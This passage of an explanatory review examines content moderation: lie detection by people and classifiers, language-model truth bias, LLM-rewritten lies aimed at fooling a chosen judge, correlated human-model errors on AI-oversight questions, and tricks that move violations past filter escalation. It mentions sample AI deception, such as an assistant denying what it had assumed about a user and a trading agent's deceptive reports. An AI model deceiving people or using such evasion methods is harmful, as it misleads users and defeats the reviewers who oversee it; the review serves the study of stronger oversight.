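When two users give contradictory accounts, a moderator can't believe both, and truth-default theory doesn't predict which one they will believe. If they read the report first and the reported user's answer only on appeal, they may accept the report at first and treat the answer as an excuse. That would favour whoever complains first, though the experiments on single statements don't test this.

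### Automated lie detection

Software appears to be much better than people at telling lies from truth. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research and pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers that judged written or transcribed statements. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to an equal mix of truths and lies.

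The classifiers' results can't be fairly compared with the human accuracy of 54%, because most of the classifiers had learned from labelled examples from the same collection as the test statements, whereas the people had no training and judged different statements. When researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset, its accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points on average. In some earlier studies, classifiers that had learned from lies about one subject did no better than chance on another.

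Large language models, which researchers mostly used by giving them instructions, were 1.2 points less accurate at detecting lies than older statistical methods. Smaller language models such as BERT, which researchers usually train further on examples of lies, were 3.5 points more accurate. The search for studies ended in March 2025 and found only 12 reports with usable results for large language models, so the comparison is a poor guide to current models.

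A more lasting problem is that researchers often don't know for certain which statements are lies. Only 12% of the reports used statements that anyone could verify. In 26%, researchers inferred which were lies, sometimes from the impressions of human raters. A classifier that learns from those impressions may learn only what people find suspicious.

Fake reviews were the subject of 42% of the reports, and a quarter of all reports used the same collections of hotel reviews. In those collections, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. This can inflate the results, because a classifier could score well by learning how the two groups write, which wouldn't help much against a hotel owner who writes fake reviews of their own hotel.

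Accuracy also falls when lies are rare, as they probably are in most reviews and reports on a platform. When 90% of the statements in a test were of one kind, the classifiers averaged 83.6% accuracy, less than the 90% a program would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove such shortcuts. They asked people to argue for a given statement and recorded whether each writer believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was correct. Several kinds of model did well on older datasets but performed near chance on these arguments. The large language models tended to treat factual correctness as a sign of honesty.

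Confusing lies with false statements hardly matters for some moderation rules. A platform that bans false medical claims needs to know whether a cure works, not whether the seller believes in it. The confusion matters a great deal for fake reviews, because someone who has never visited a hotel can copy accurate details from its website.

### Truth bias in language models

Language models can also have a truth bias, sometimes a stronger one than people have. In a 2024 experiment by Markowitz and Hancock, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged almost every statement true, even when the prompt was meant to make them suspicious. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found less truth bias in models that reason before answering, but still more than in people. Several models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognizing true statements but poor at detecting lies.

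More recent results for language models are close to the human ones. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made 39,200 judgments about 700 statements. The statements included hotel reviews, court testimony, opinions about friends and interviews with students who might have cheated. The models recognized about 61% of the truths and 45% of the lies.

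The study's main finding is that instructions easily changed the models' bias. Each prompt described one of seven theories of deception, and half the time the model also received passages from academic works on that theory. The passages made almost no difference to accuracy. The table shows four of the theories, with results averaged over prompts with and without the passages.

| Theory in the prompt | Judged true | Truths recognized | Lies recognized | Average of the last two |
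|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 88% | 89% | 13% | 51% |
| Information manipulation theory | 68% | 68% | 31% | 49% |
| Details and complications | 47% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Verifiability approach | 32% | 39% | 78% | 59% |

The last column weights truths and lies equally, unlike the paper's own measure of accuracy. Markowitz and Levine report 57.9% accuracy for the prompt based on truth-default theory, almost as high as the best result, but 59% of the statements were true, so a model that labeled every statement true would have scored slightly higher. With equal weighting, that prompt was barely better than guessing. The prompts based on the two theories that direct attention to a statement's content did somewhat better.

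A platform can therefore make a credulous language model suspicious with a few lines of text, which is much easier than changing the habits of thousands of moderators. But as with people, most of the effect is that the model misses fewer lies and wrongly flags more true statements. Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably fix this either, since Velutharambath and colleagues found that it replaced the truth bias with a bias towards calling statements deceptive.

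All these models judged the text alone. A filter that could search the web or read an account's history might do better because, according to Levine, evidence exposes most lies. These experiments didn't test such a filter or the strongest current models.

### Rewriting a lie to suit its judge

The liars in the studies so far wrote for a general reader, but a liar who knows who will judge a statement can tailor it to that judge. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used a language model to rewrite lies in this way, then tested them on both people and software. This is the most direct test of whether the same trick fools both.

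The statements came from an existing collection of personal stories. One group had written about something that happened to them in the previous six months and added a short summary. Other people had read only the summary and invented a matching story, as if it had happened to them. The test used 243 true stories and 262 invented ones. Only invented stories were rewritten, so any change in performance came from the rewriting.

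In the first experiment, 981 people recruited online each rated ten stories from 0 to 10. Some rated how truthful each story seemed. Others rated only how detailed it was, because earlier research had found that true accounts tend to contain more detail and that people judge truthfulness better when they focus on detail alone. At least two people, and usually three, rated each story.

Kleinberg and colleagues measured performance with d. They subtracted the average rating of invented stories from the average rating of true ones, then divided the difference by how much the ratings varied. A d of zero means people couldn't tell the two kinds of story apart, and a negative d means they found the invented stories more convincing.

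People who judged truthfulness directly scored −0.07 on the original stories, no better than chance. Those who rated detail scored 0.30, a modest but real ability to tell true stories from invented ones. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the invented stories in two ways, both meant to convince people. After either rewrite, ratings of detail no longer reliably separated true stories from invented ones. With one version, people who judged truthfulness directly trusted the invented stories more than the true ones (d = −0.25).

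Two classifiers judged the same stories. A simple one that counted words and short phrases was right 64% of the time on the original stories and 64% to 65% of the time on the rewritten ones. The accuracy of a small language model trained for the task fell from 78% to 71% with one kind of rewriting and to 77% with the other. Rewriting aimed at human readers therefore had little effect on the classifiers.

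The second experiment tested whether this happened because the rewriting had been aimed at people. GPT-4o was given some information about how each judge worked and rewrote each invented story twice, once for people who would judge its detail and once for the word-counting classifier. Another 302 people rated the results, this time only for detail. The table includes the original stories from the first experiment for comparison.

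| Invented stories | People, d | Classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 64% |
| Rewritten for people | −0.04 | 63% |
| Rewritten for the classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

Each kind of rewriting reduced its intended judge to chance and left the other about as good as before. The paper's abstract gives a wider range for judges who weren't the target, including 63% to 78% accuracy for machines, but the 78%, like the 0.30 for people, comes from original stories that nobody had rewritten.

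The results also give a trick effect for the classifier, which missed 20% of the original invented stories and 45% of those rewritten to fool it, an increase of 25 percentage points. Rewriting them to fool people raised its miss rate by only 3 points. The classifier wasn't a good lie detector to begin with, since it wrongly called 54% of the true stories invented. The ratings of detail have no cut-off between true and false, so people's miss rates can't be calculated in the same way.

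Another 244 people rated how realistically each story followed from its original summary, and the original and rewritten versions scored almost the same, so the rewriting had not simply produced different stories.

The study included no version aimed at both people and the classifier. This is its most important gap, because someone who expects a filter and then a moderator would want a lie that gets past both. The stories rewritten for people used less common vocabulary than those rewritten for the classifier, so fooling both might involve some compromise, but nothing in the results suggests that it would be impossible.

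Length was another clue to the rewritten lies, but neither judge used it well. The true stories averaged more than 300 words, while the invented ones averaged about 240 after rewriting for people and 215 after rewriting for the classifier. By the formula Loconte and colleagues use to convert such differences into accuracy, someone who called the longer stories true would have been right about two thirds of the time. Length would make a poor permanent rule, because a more careful liar could easily write a longer story. But the result suggests that a judge has a better chance when looking for something the liar didn't expect.

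### How far the rewriting results apply to moderation

The experiment still differs from real content moderation. The judges weren't moderators, and they typically spent about a minute on each story, three times as long as the moderators in India had per item. The judges had no evidence to check and weren't warned that software might have rewritten the stories. The stories were about ordinary events in people's lives, and nobody stood to lose money by believing them.

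The classifiers are further from current practice than the people are. The rewriting targeted only the word-counting model, which ignores word order almost completely. A filter built on a large language model wouldn't depend on such a short list of telltale words. It might be harder to target or might have other weaknesses, but we can't tell which from this study.

The liar's advantage also depended on knowing the judge. A platform can't hide people's tendency to trust detailed accounts, but it can keep a filter's workings secret and retrain the filter. Even so, an attacker who can submit many posts may learn what gets through. GPT-4o had only one attempt at each story and never saw the judge's response, so someone who could keep trying might do better.

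For moderators, the first experiment may matter more than the second. People who simply asked themselves whether a story was true showed no measurable ability to tell true stories from false ones, even before the rewriting. A platform that relies on moderators to sense which appeals are honest therefore has a problem even if nobody uses a language model to write them.

### Repeated claims and professional moderators

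Repetition can make a false claim more convincing, even when the claim is no better written. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Moderators may be especially exposed to it because they see the same rumours again and again. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on moderators at the contracting firm TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines.

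In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After some unrelated questions, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The paper describes this difference of 3.2 percentage points as a 7.1% increase, which is relative to the rate for new headlines. The difference was similar for true and false headlines.

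The researchers then tested a simple remedy on another 239 moderators. When first shown the headlines, some moderators again rated how interesting each one was, while the rest rated how accurate it was. Repetition made false headlines more believable to the first group but not to the second. The remedy also worked in surveys of about 2,200 members of the public in the two countries.

A general warning doesn't seem to be enough. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no significant difference in the size of the effect between studies that warned people that some statements might be false and studies that didn't. Judging each claim as it appears may work better because people have to think about it, whereas after a general warning they have to decide when to be careful.

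Moderators who check facts already judge accuracy as part of their work, so repetition may affect them less. It could have more effect on someone who is checking a post for nudity or threats and reads a false claim in passing. Lin and colleagues suggest occasionally asking moderators to judge accuracy even when it isn't their main task. That would take time many moderators don't have.

The experiment involved a single earlier exposure, less than one work shift before the test, and the moderators rated headlines instead of deciding what to remove. Other research suggests that the effect grows with further exposures, so a 3-point change after one exposure could understate the effect on someone who sees a rumour every day for months, but nobody in this study saw a headline that often.

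Repetition doesn't directly affect a filter that judges each post separately, but it can affect the filter indirectly through moderators. Platforms often train filters on moderators' decisions, so if repetition has led moderators to pass a false claim, the next version of the filter may learn to pass it too.

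## Whether people and models miss the same items

The case for mixed review, in which filters and moderators share the decisions, depends on the two making different mistakes. A filter trained on moderators' decisions may learn to miss the same posts they do. If it does, sending a post to both gives a platform little more protection than using either alone.

The argument has four premises:

- People catch much of what filters miss.
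- The items that filters miss reach a person.
- The person judges them on their own evidence.
- An adversary can't easily aim at both.

If any of these premises is false, mixed review protects much less than it seems to. Whether an item reaches a person, and what else that person sees, depends largely on how the platform organizes its work. The other two premises are about the reviewers themselves, and researchers can test them by giving people and models the same items.

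### The joint miss rate

Suppose a filter misses 10% of rule-breaking posts and a moderator misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of the posts (10% × 20%) will get past both. More will get past both if the posts that are hard for the filter are also harder than usual for the moderator.

Error correlation measures how far two reviewers tend to be wrong on the same items, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). With miss rates e₁ and e₂ and an error correlation of ρ on rule-breaking posts, the share that both miss is:

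joint miss rate = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses this formula in a theory of human-AI teams. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two reviewers. In the example, the square root is 0.12. A correlation of 0.41 would give 0.02 + 0.41 × 0.12, or about 6.9%, more than three times the 2% rate for unrelated mistakes.

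| Error correlation | Both miss | Filter's misses that the moderator catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 4.4% | 56% |
| 0.41 | 6.9% | 31% |
| 0.60 | 9.2% | 8% |
| 0.67 | 10.0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.41, a moderator who catches 80% of all rule-breaking posts catches only 31% of those that get past the filter. A platform that tested its moderators on a general sample of rule-breaking posts would greatly overestimate how many of the filter's misses they can catch.

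The table stops at 0.67 because the joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, here 10%. A trick that changes one reviewer's miss rate therefore also changes the range of possible correlations. Suppose a disguise raises the filter's miss rate to 80% and leaves the moderator's at 20%, which is close to what Jian and colleagues found for disguised Chinese posts. The correlation then can't exceed 0.25. Even at a correlation of zero, both reviewers miss 16% of the posts, more than twice the earlier 6.9%. So a trick can lower the correlation while letting many more posts past both reviewers.

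The formula also assumes that both reviewers see every post and that the platform acts on a post if either one flags it. Under that rule, two reviewers who each wrongly flag 5% of acceptable posts will together wrongly flag between 5% and 10% of them.

### People and models on the same safety questions

The correlation of 0.41 comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 3,957 questions to 416 people recruited online and to two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from eight datasets on judgments that matter for overseeing AI. Some asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task as unsafe. Others tested factual or cultural knowledge. Three people answered each question without help, and the researchers used their most common answer as the human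 answer.

People were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%, but often on different questions. The table compares people's answers with each model's.

| | Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Only people right | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Only the model right | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Best possible combination | 78.0% | 76.6% |

The best possible combination of people's and Sonnet's answers is right whenever either of them is right. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 13% of the questions, and the best combination would have been right on 87%.

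People corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's mistakes, well below their 62.5% accuracy overall, so the questions Sonnet got wrong were also much harder for people. On this evidence, people can usefully catch many of a model's mistakes, but not most.

People could still correct more of a model's mistakes than a second model could. On the 3,163 questions held back for testing, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between the two models. Sonnet alone got 67.0% of these questions right. The best possible combination with Gemini would have raised that to 74.9%, and the best possible combination with people to 79.1%. Gemini could therefore correct about 24% of Sonnet's mistakes and people about 37%, even though people were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

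Whether people caught what Sonnet missed depended on the task. Among the simpler household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. In reports from an AI trading agent that had received inside information, people corrected 31 of Sonnet's false alarms, but they caught none of the deceptive reports that Sonnet missed and overlooked four that it caught.

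The correlation of 0.41 combines misses with false alarms, so it can be badly misleading about how often people and models miss the same items. Models can lean heavily towards one kind of error. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models as moderators, Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of harmful content but wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content. Suppose a second reviewer misses 50% of the harmful items, including every one that Llama misses, and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If half the items are harmful and the two reviewers' false alarms are unrelated, the overall error correlation is about −0.3. That figure makes the reviewers seem to complement each other well, even though the second catches none of the harmful items that Llama misses.

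The questions were also unusually hard because Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Combining answers can't improve them much when they are already nearly perfect. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to everyday moderation, and the correlation may not either. None of the people were recruited as moderators, and three people voting are usually more accurate than one person working through a queue.

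### Choosing whom to believe

The 78.0% is a ceiling, because reaching it would require knowing whether the human or the model is right whenever they disagree. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and reviewers, with several rules for choosing between the human answer and the model's. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of human or model alone.

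Confidence was often a poor guide to accuracy. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked. A rule that accepted consistent answers therefore kept these wrong answers, even though people had answered correctly.

Guo and colleagues argue that above a certain error correlation, no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better member of a team. For two equally accurate reviewers who do little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, that threshold roughly equals their accuracy. Here it would be around 0.64, well above the correlation of 0.41, so in theory there was room for improvement. The approximation holds only near chance, so it is little use for a filter that misses only 10% of violations.

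A platform that mainly wants to avoid misses can act whenever either the model or the human reviewer flags an item, so it doesn't need to know which one is right. It then has to accept the extra false alarms and pay for a person to review everything.

### When people saw the model's answers

Other groups of people answered the same questions with a model's help. Some saw up to three suggested answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. Others got a list of smaller questions from Gemini, with its high-confidence answers already filled in. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

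| Help | People right | Right when the model was wrong | Error correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 0.39 |
| Sonnet's suggestions | 61.7% | 20.6% | 0.62 |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 0.41 |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 0.68 |

When people saw Sonnet's suggestions, their overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. Their own mistakes resembled Sonnet's about as closely as Gemini's mistakes did. A platform that tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice that human review had become a much weaker check on the model.

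The suggestions often included the right answer. In the questions about deceptive messages, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they didn't know which suggestion was Sonnet's top one. In one case, an AI assumed that a user was male and then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three people who judged this without help called it deceptive, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions did not.

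This looks like automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output when their own evidence should have led them to another answer. But Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned people to the groups at random, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group. The models that helped people also couldn't search the web, while the models in the comparison could for two of the datasets. On one of these datasets, a set of factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26 points when they had Sonnet's suggestions, but those suggestions may have been worse than the answers Sonnet gave in the comparison.

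### Real and synthetic photographs

A second study, *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), tested a trick closer to one a moderator might face. It examined whether people and models can recognize fabricated evidence, such as a photograph of a damaged parcel that someone submits to get a refund. The study used 200 real photographs and six synthetic versions of each, one from each of six image generators. Four models judged all 1,400 images, and each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20, half of them real.

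People missed 34.6% of the synthetic images and wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real ones. The models never rejected a real photograph but missed between 42% and 68% of the synthetic ones.

People's errors correlated with any one model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while models' errors correlated with each other's at 0.66 to 0.84. Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of the images, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. The human majority was therefore right on more than half of the images that most models got wrong, a better result than in the study by Shi and colleagues.

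They could do this partly because they considered whether a scene made sense. One synthetic image showed burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would put inedible toast on a plate with good food, but all four models classified it as real with high confidence. The same suspicion could mislead people, who rejected 51% of the real receipts, often because of creases and crooked text that are normal on receipts.

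The image generator greatly affected both people and models. The last column shows how often both could have missed the same image, given their separate miss rates. For example, if people miss 52% of a set of images and a model misses 94%, their misses must overlap on at least 46% of the images.

| Image generator | People miss | Models miss, average | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 52% | 94% | 46–52% |
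| GPT-Image-1.5 | 48% | 85% | 33–48% |
| Flux-2-Max | 49% | 80% | 29–49% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 7% | 2% | 0–2% |

Someone who switched from the most easily detected of these generators to the least would get roughly half of their images past both a person and a typical model, up from 2% at most, without needing to know how either reviewer works. This is evidence against the premise that it's hard for an adversary to fool both, at least with fabricated photographs.

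The correlation can also depend on the mix of items. Even if people and models missed images independently within each generator's output, the differences between the six generators would produce a correlation of about 0.25 across all the synthetic images. A different mix of generators would give a different correlation with the same people and models.

Tan and colleagues told participants that some images might be synthetic, so the participants were probably more suspicious than a moderator would be. They also had to judge from the image alone, whereas a platform may have the customer's history or a delivery record.

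### A second model as the check

Platforms could also check one model's decisions with another, which would be much cheaper than paying a person, but the photographs suggest this adds little protection. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all four would have missed only about 10%.

Other subjects show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but on some of these too many of the others were wrong together for the vote to succeed. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 87% figure doesn't carry over to moderation, because all reviewers who wrongly pass a post give the same wrong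 answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after controlling for other things they had in common. If this holds for moderation, two strong filters will each miss fewer posts than two weak ones, but the second will be less useful as a check on the first.

### Shared errors in forecasting

People and models can also make similar errors when neither has seen the other's answer and nobody can look up the right one. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The error correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

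These figures compare the gaps between forecasts and outcomes, not joint misses, so two forecasts that are both slightly too high count as sharing an error even if both are nearly right. The 0.963 may also be unreliable, because the human forecasts on ForecastBench had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 or lower. Forecasts that bad suggest a problem with the data or the format, which could have affected both people and models.

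The study's theoretical result is more useful for moderation. Byun and Wilder consider a person who doesn't know how good a model is and wants a rule for using its predictions that can't do worse than ignoring them. If the person knew the model's quality, any new information from it would help. Without that knowledge, the person can be sure of a gain when the two sets of errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, as long as the model's predictions carry at least some information. When the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires:

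γ < δ × V

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the model's errors and the person's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's prediction and the truth, and V is the share of the variation in the person's judgment that is noise. When their errors overlap more, relying on the model is safe only if the model is better or the person is worse. The proof concerns numerical predictions with normally distributed errors, but a platform facing a new trick has a similar problem, because it doesn't yet know how much the trick has weakened its filter.

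Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the prompt. The correlation between the two sets of errors turned negative in only one of 12 cases, when the prompt asked for contrarian forecasts of the experiments. The model's forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with the human forecasts gave a slightly better result than before. As with people and Gemini in the safety questions, the less accurate source was more useful in combination.

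### What experiments on human-AI teams add

Many more experiments have measured how well people and AI perform together, but without reporting whether the two make the same mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of these experiments from 2020 to 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

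Teams of people and AI did better than either partner alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, so a platform would have done better to use only the AI. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%.

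Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, moderators may struggle to know when to trust it on whether a story is true, because people judge that little better than chance. They may do better with disguised posts that people can read easily.

These results don't show that people and AI miss the same items, because in more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output before making the final decision. A team can do badly because the person knew nothing that the AI didn't, or because the person knew something more but deferred to the AI. People who saw Sonnet's suggestions made fewer corrections, which suggests that deference is at least part of the explanation.

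Researchers have since questioned how widely the negative result applies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable.

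Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. Teams with both feedback and explanations tended to beat the better partner (g = 0.30), though the estimate was also consistent with no effect. Teams with explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain this. If feedback is the cause, platforms should tell moderators when they have been wrong, though moderators can't learn from misses that nobody reports or appeals.

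In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, a platform might have a person check a seller's history while the filter reads the advertisement, instead of having both read it.

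### What a trick could change

None of these studies measures how strongly human and model errors correlate on moderation items designed to fool a reviewer. The synthetic photographs come closest, but they weren't designed to exploit a particular reviewer's weaknesses, and the people who judged them weren't moderators. The correlation on deceptive items could be higher or lower than on ordinary ones.

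People and models often fail on the same ordinary items because those items are hard for anyone, for example because their meaning is ambiguous. A trick adds another cause of failure, which may affect only people or only models. If a disguise makes a filter miss 80% of posts that people can still read easily, moderators would easily catch most of the new misses, far more than a correlation of 0.41 on plain posts would suggest.

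A code that neither reviewer knows has the opposite effect. Suppose a filter misses 10% of ordinary violations, a moderator misses 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both miss the same violation 2% of the time. If one violation in ten uses a new code that both always miss, the joint miss rate rises to 11.8%, and the correlation between their misses rises from zero to about 0.37. A platform that tested both reviewers only on posts without the code would find no correlation.

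There is little direct evidence on whether an adversary can deliberately fool both human moderators and model filters. In Kleinberg and colleagues' experiment, the rewritten lies fooled only their intended target, either people or models, but none was meant to fool both. With photographs, a better image generator was enough to fool both. An adversary might also put two tricks in one post, one for each reviewer, but these could interfere with each other, because a moderator who notices an odd disguise may become more suspicious of the rest of the post.

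Moderators are probably harder to practise on than filters, because a decision may take hours and the next post may go to a different moderator. But an adversary who can't learn from the decisions can still keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting past both reviewers, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 33%. If each has a 6.9% chance, that rises to 76%. Real attempts won't be fully independent, and a platform can stop most of them by banning the account after a few failures.

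To measure the overlap properly, researchers would have to give current filters and working moderators the same violations with and without the tricks, and count the items that both miss. Platforms are in the best position to do this, but their existing records won't be enough if moderators mostly see posts that a filter or a user has already flagged. Platforms would also need moderators to review a random sample of the posts that the filter passed, without telling them the filter's decision.

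## What happens when a filter hands items to a person

A moderator can catch a post the filter missed only if the post reaches them. Having moderators review every post would cost most platforms too much, so the filter's output usually determines which posts they see. Passing a post from the filter to a moderator is called escalation.

When a post does reach a moderator, they may see the filter's verdict next to it. If they accept the verdict instead of judging the post themselves, their review adds very little.

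### Escalation by confidence

A filter built on a language model can estimate the probability that a post breaks a rule. A platform might remove posts that score at least 95%, pass those that score below 20%, and send the rest to moderators. Moderators then spend their time on the posts that are hardest for the filter to judge.

Sending uncertain posts to a moderator works only if the filter tends to be unsure about the posts it gets wrong. It may well be unsure about an ambiguous joke. But if a disguise makes a threat look like harmless nonsense, the filter can pass it with high confidence, and no moderator will see it.

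Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules. The filter flags 700, marks 100 as doubtful and passes 200. Moderators see only the doubtful posts and catch 80% of them. The 20 they miss and the 200 the filter passed stay up, for a total of 220. Then someone finds a trick that moves 90 of the doubtful posts to the passed pile. Moderators now see only 10 violations and miss 2, so 292 stay up, even though moderators still catch 80% of the violations they see.

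The table adds two larger tricks, each affecting 500 posts the filter would otherwise have flagged. Moderators catch 80% of the doubtful posts in every row.

| | Flagged | Doubtful | Passed | Missed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trick | 700 | 100 | 200 | 220 |
| 90 doubtful posts move to passed | 700 | 10 | 290 | 292 |
| 500 flagged posts move to passed | 200 | 100 | 700 | 720 |
| 500 flagged posts move to doubtful | 200 | 600 | 200 | 320 |

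Better moderators would hardly help in the second and third rows, because even perfect ones would leave up 290 violations in the second and 700 in the third. In the last row, the trick also works on the filter, but it makes the filter's result uncertain, and moderators catch most of the affected posts. However, they would have six times as many doubtful violations to review, and with less time for each, they might catch fewer than 80%.

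A trick's effect on the filter's confidence can therefore matter more than its effect on the filter's accuracy.

### How well confidence picks out mistakes

A filter is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. *Safety-Flag* measured calibration for six open general-purpose models and found all of them overconfident.

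The platform can correct a model's stated confidence by converting each probability to log-odds, dividing by a constant called the temperature, and converting the result back. With the best temperature for each model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. For Llama-3.1-8B that temperature was 9, which turns a stated confidence of 99.99% into about 74%.

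The correction makes it easier to choose a sensible cut-off, but it doesn't change the order of the posts. If a platform has enough moderators to review the tenth of its posts with the lowest confidence scores, they will get the same posts as before. They still won't see a violation that a trick has given a high confidence score.

How much people can help depends on that order. If people reviewed the half of the items each model was least confident about, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the other half would be 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items. OLMo-2-7B's would still be about 25%, compared with 32% on all items. Few platforms could afford to have people review half of their posts.

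OLMo's results also show why an average can mislead. Its overall calibration error was among the smallest, at 13 percentage points, but the error was 6 points on harmless items and 31 on harmful ones, the only items a filter can miss. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items. The models tested are mostly small and older, and only one of the seven sets of items includes jailbreak-style prompts, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a current filter would handle a new trick.

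### Learning when to escalate

A platform can combine several measures of confidence. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to predict when a language model's moderation decision would be wrong. The simpler model used the probabilities of the possible answers and the confidence expressed in the language model's written output.

The language model could also answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy didn't settle the case. A platform could use these answers to send cases with unclear evidence to a senior moderator and cases with unclear rules to the people who write the policy.

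On a set of English texts, the method worked much better than simple confidence rules. With GPT-4o mini, the best simple rule escalated 331 of roughly 900 decisions at a reported cost of $132, compared with 148 decisions and $38 for the new method. Judging from the published figures, the new method caught about two thirds of the model's 150 errors, which included false alarms and misses.

The $38 is too low because the cost formula removes the charge for each caught error and then subtracts the same charge again. If the platform pays for every review and every uncaught error, the new method costs roughly $125, the simple rule costs roughly $225, and never escalating anything costs $127. The method clearly beats the simple rule, but in this example it saves almost nothing compared with having no moderators.

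That result depends heavily on the relative costs of reviews and errors. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, which they based on lost business. If a missed threat costs as much as a hundred reviews, escalation is easily worth it.

The results on videos were mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the method sent only 20 decisions to a person, although 45 of the model's decisions in the test were wrong, so at least 25 errors were never reviewed. The reported cost still fell from $51 to $40. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their confidence and made it less reliable.

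### Confident errors in hate speech labelling

The way a filter learns can also make it more confident in its mistakes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Some learned from 3,800 human labels and others from about 25,000 labels by a language model. Labels from GPT-5.2 gave better results than human labels on three of the four types of classifier, at roughly a tenth of the cost.

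But the classifiers that learned from language models were more confident when they were wrong. The ranges below cover the four types.

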